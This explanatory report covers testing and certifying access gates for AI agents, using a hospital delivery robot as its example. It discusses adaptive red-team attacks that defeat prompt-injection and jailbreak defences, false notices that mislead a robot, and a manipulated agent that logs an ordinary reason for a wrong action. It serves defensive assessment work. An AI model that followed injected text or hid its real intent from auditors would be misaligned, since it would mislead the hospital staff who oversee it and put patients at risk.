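The proposed test also disturbs the agent's work, because a smooth run may never expose faults in how the gate handles revoked permissions or repeated requests. The tester would withdraw a permission halfway through a task, delay a reply so that the agent tries again, or offer the agent a plan that needs too much access. The results would separate forbidden requests that the gate blocked, forbidden requests that it carried out, and permitted plans that it wrongly rejected. Scoring the gate this way lets the agent complete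 the task by any permitted route.

Zhou and Zhang propose this test as a direction for research and haven't built it. A simple count would also give a bed number the same weight as a psychiatric diagnosis, so a hospital would have to weight the fields by the harm they could do. Counting is even harder for an agent that can send email, because the number of possible messages is practically unlimited. The tester would have to count recipients or kinds of content instead.

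### What a clean test proves

A gate that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them later. If it wrongly admits each forbidden request with probability p, and the requests are independent, it passes a test of n requests without a mistake with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The value of p at which that probability falls to 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

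p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The gate in Chepuri and Srivastava's trials rejected all 109 forbidden actions, which gives a bound of 2.7%. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3/n:

| Forbidden requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 109 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

To show in this way that a gate fails less than once in 10,000 forbidden requests, a tester needs about 30,000 such requests without a failure. This is feasible for a program but hardly for a robot that takes two minutes to reach a door, since one robot would have to drive day and night for almost six weeks.

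The requests also have to be independent, and repeated trials of one attack are not, because a gate that handles a changed destination correctly once will probably do so ten times. Chepuri and Srivastava used only six kinds of attack. If each kind counted as one trial, the bound would be at least 39% instead of 2.7%. Neither figure is the gate's true failure rate, but the gap between them shows how much the bound depends on the variety of attacks tested.

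### Attackers who adapt

The formula also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a gate handles 9,999 of 10,000 possible requests correctly but wrongly opens for one station whose name contains an apostrophe. A tester who picks 109 requests at random has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. An attacker who finds it, perhaps by reading the program's code, will send that request every time and always succeed. The 0.01% failure rate is correct for random requests but doesn't predict how often this attacker will get in.

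Organisations use red teams, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission. In an adaptive test, the red team knows how the defence works and changes its attack after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

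Many of those defences relied on a model's training, its instructions or a filter that classified text. The result therefore applies to the parts of a gate that use a language model, such as the program that writes Progent's rules, but not directly to a check that compares a destination with a signed mission. Rewriting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, one of the two planners followed the rewritten texts less often than the fixed ones.

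A red team's report should state how long the team tried, what it knew about the gate and how many attempts it made. Two people failing to break a gate in an afternoon is weaker evidence that it is secure than ten people failing in a month with access to the code. The owner should also judge the gate by the best attack rather than the average one, because a real attacker would reuse the best.

The tester can also skip the search for a clever attack and assume that one has already worked. To do this, the tester replaces the agent's model with a program that tries every forbidden action it can, much as Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova made ELBA's agent obey every injected instruction. This tests the gate without relying on the model to resist attacks. It can't show whether the agent can be persuaded to take a harmful action that the gate permits, so the hospital still needs the red team. Either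 test should run on a copy of the gate with no route to real systems, given what happened in AISI's test.

### Two gates in a row

If one gate misses 5% of attacks, a second gate with the same miss rate seems to reduce the total to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. This is correct only if the gates fail independently. In general, the chance that both miss an attack is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

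Suppose 10,000 attacks reach two gates, and each gate alone would miss 500 of them. The result depends on how many attacks fool both:

| How the second gate does on the 500 attacks that the first missed | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| Misses 5%, as it does overall | 25 (0.25%) |
| Misses 60% | 300 (3%) |
| Misses all of them | 500 (5%) |

In the last two rows, the second gate still misses 5% overall, but its misses fall on the same difficult attacks as the first gate's. This is likely when two scanners use the same language model or the same list of forbidden functions. Two doors that both rely on the fleet server for the robot's position will also fail together if the server is wrong. A badge reader and the server are a better pair because they don't share this weakness.

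Testing the two gates separately can't show which row applies, so the tester has to send the same attacks to both gates and count how many get through both. The second gate also adds mistaken refusals. If each gate independently and wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests, almost 4% of permitted requests will be refused.

### Proving a policy

A formal proof covers every request that a policy's terms can describe, including the ones no tester would think of. Suppose the pharmacy hatch follows this rule:

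open if (signed mission and supervisor's approval) or maintenance mode

The hospital wants to know whether the hatch can ever open without a signed mission. A solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, searches for a combination of conditions that would break this requirement. It finds that the hatch opens without a mission in maintenance mode. After someone changes the rule so that maintenance mode can only close the hatch, the solver reports that no such combination exists, which proves that the revised rule meets the requirement.

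A person could check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions by hand. Forty such conditions have about a trillion combinations, but a solver can often rule out large groups of them in one step.

The proof concerns the written rule, while the hospital cares about what the robot and its software can actually do. Zhou and Zhang express the link between the two as

α(E) ⊆ P

As before, E is everything the installed controls let through, and P is everything the policy permits. The function α translates real operations, such as a request to a particular server, into the policy's terms. A program can check this condition if three things are true. The policy and the tool descriptions must be simple enough that the program can always reach an answer. The translation must include every resource an operation might touch, even if it sometimes includes too many. The agent must also have no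 way around the controls.

The proof is only as reliable as the tools' descriptions, and it can't show that the hospital wrote the rule it wanted. It can show that the rules never contradict the requirement, so testers can concentrate on the proof's assumptions, for example by looking for an unlisted route to the hatch.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Evidence from daily operation is useful only if nobody can change it without being detected. A tamper-evident log links its entries through hashes, as measured start-up does when it records a robot's software. Each hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash, so deleting entry 500 from a log of 9,000 changes every later hash.

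An attacker who controls the log's server could recalculate all those hashes, so the server regularly sends its latest hash to an outside witness, such as another hospital, which stores it with the time. If it does so every minute, an attacker can rewrite only the last minute of the log unnoticed. Auditors should also compare the hashes they receive, because the server could show each of them a different log.

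For a large log, the hashes can form a tree in which each one combines the two below it. An auditor can then use about 20 hashes to check that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries. The auditor doesn't need to read the other entries, which also protects patients' privacy.

None of this reveals a request that the gate never logged. The pharmacy hatch could close this gap by opening only after the log confirms that it has recorded the request, but then a broken log server would stop all deliveries. A hospital might accept that for controlled drugs but not for a ward door.

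A hash chain only partly answers Booth and colleagues' question about logging an agent's intent. It can prove that the agent's stated reason hasn't changed since the agent wrote it, but not that the reason was the real one. A manipulated agent may give an ordinary reason for driving to the wrong ward.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

A test result describes the system that the tester examined. If the supplier then replaces the robot's language model, the report is still genuine but no longer describes the robot in the corridor. In November 2026, Shajari proposed tying permission to such evidence, under the name assurance-conditioned authorization. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

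Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and nobody has withdrawn it or let it expire. It is applicable if the conditions under which it was gathered still hold. In the hospital, this could work as follows:

1. In March, the robot completes 3,000 varied test errands without a wrong delivery, using version 4 of its model. If the errands were independent, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1%.
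2. The hospital's policy treats this as enough to let the robot deliver medicine alone. The hospital has also set a ceiling on what the robot may ever do, and no evidence can lift the robot above it.
3. In June, the supplier installs version 5. The March report remains valid, but it no longer applies.
4. The system recalculates the robot's permissions. Until new tests support version 5, a nurse has to approve each delivery.
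5. The epoch number rises, so approvals from before the change no longer work.

A system's permissions can also shrink when the system hasn't changed. Shajari's trading agent may at first place orders of up to $10,000 on its own, below a ceiling of $30,000. When the simulated market enters a state that the evidence doesn't cover, the agent can no longer trade with real money and may only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It regains its earlier permission when the market returns to normal.

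The same evidence can lead to different permissions because the method doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could continue trading with real money, up to $5,000 per order. The method requires the hospital to write down which evidence each permission depends on. Shajari also tested an irrelevant change, a new colour theme for the agent's dashboard, and the permissions correctly stayed the same.

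The scenarios confirm that the program follows its rules, but the result depends on whether someone has linked the evidence to the right conditions. If nobody has recorded that the March tests took place in daylight, the robot will keep its full permissions at night. The system also has to detect when conditions change, which is difficult when a supplier updates a model on its own server without telling anyone. An attacker might also exploit the system's caution by triggering a false alarm that takes every robot off medicine deliveries.

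Shajari argues that an agent that learns new skills shouldn't automatically keep its old permissions, and that someone else must judge whether its evidence is sufficient. Its successful errands can count in its favour, but only if the records come from a source it can't alter.

### NIST's work on AI agents

Standards could spare each hospital from inventing its own tests, but those for AI agents are at an early stage. Comments on Booth and colleagues' concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, announced a talk for 10 November on what NIST had learned from the responses and how they had shaped a planned demonstration of identification, authentication and authorization for AI agents.

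The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the comments and lists the project as still soliciting feedback, with no fixed deadline. Public input will inform a draft project description, which comes before any system is built.

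The first phase would cover agents inside an organisation, where the owner has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first phase would therefore include the hospital's own delivery agent but not a visiting contractor's robot or a customer's shopping assistant, for which the least information is available at the gate.

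In a post about the comments, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades, which supports its plan to build on existing standards. Companies also answered a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among them that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't yet cover everything agents need. Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson were among those that wanted unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed.

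NIST is also planning control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The name changed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. As of 20 October, NIST had published a concept paper for the series and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but listed no draft for either kind of agent. Even a finished overlay would mainly identify the controls an assessor should look for. The assessor would still need to test whether those controls stop a manipulated agent.

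### Certificates for doors and robots

Door equipment has long been certified under its own standards. Two widely used ones are UL 294 in North America and the international IEC 60839-11-1. Laboratories test several things, including whether a reader resists physical attack, how long the system runs on standby power and whether the equipment still works after many thousands of uses. A certified door should reliably refuse an unknown badge, but the certificate doesn't cover cases where a robot has a genuine badge and has obeyed a false notice on the wall.

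Robot certification mostly examines the robot. In *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) describe its core as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot meets the standard's criteria. They found that safety and security standards had developed largely separately, although a security failure can make a robot unsafe. IEC TR 63069 is one attempt to join them, in which a security perimeter is defined and the safety analysis is done inside it. This works only if the perimeter keeps out an attacker's influence, but an attacker can get text past it by placing the text where an AI agent's camera will see it.

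*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens et al., 2018), a security checklist for robots from the company Alias Robotics and the University of Twente, gives more practical detail. Its checks include looking for unprotected ports behind unlocked covers and checking whether opening the casing triggers an alarm and whether the robot logs both failed and successful logins. The paper also points out that a seal reveals tampering only at the next inspection. If the hospital inspects its seals every Monday, a robot that someone opened on Tuesday could work for six days with an altered part.

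Two EU laws will also apply to many robots. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities for a set period and report those that attackers are exploiting. As adopted, the act applies in full from 11 December 2027. It classes access-control readers as important products, and manufacturers may assess their own readers only if they follow recognised standards. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It mainly aims to prevent injuries, so a robot that moves safely but delivers medicine to the wrong ward may still comply.

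| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test an AI agent at a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 294, IEC 60839-11-1 | Door equipment | No, only the gate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Readers and robots as separate products | No |
| Machinery Regulation, robot safety standards | The robot | No |
| Robot Security Framework | The robot | No |
| NIST's control overlays | Security controls around agents | No draft for agents yet |
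| NIST's agent identity project | Example systems with agents and access controls | Possibly, once NIST builds them |
| Research tests such as AgentDojo and AuthGuard-R's trials | An agent's actions, with a gate in place | Yes, but in software and without a certificate |

A hospital that buys a certified robot and a certified door gets no certificate for the two together. It would have to test them together itself, with the robot's current model, its real badge and the actual door. The tester could put up false notices, cancel a permission while the robot is in the lift, and disconnect the network halfway through an errand. The result would apply only to that combination, so the hospital would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier changes the model or an electrician replaces the door controller.
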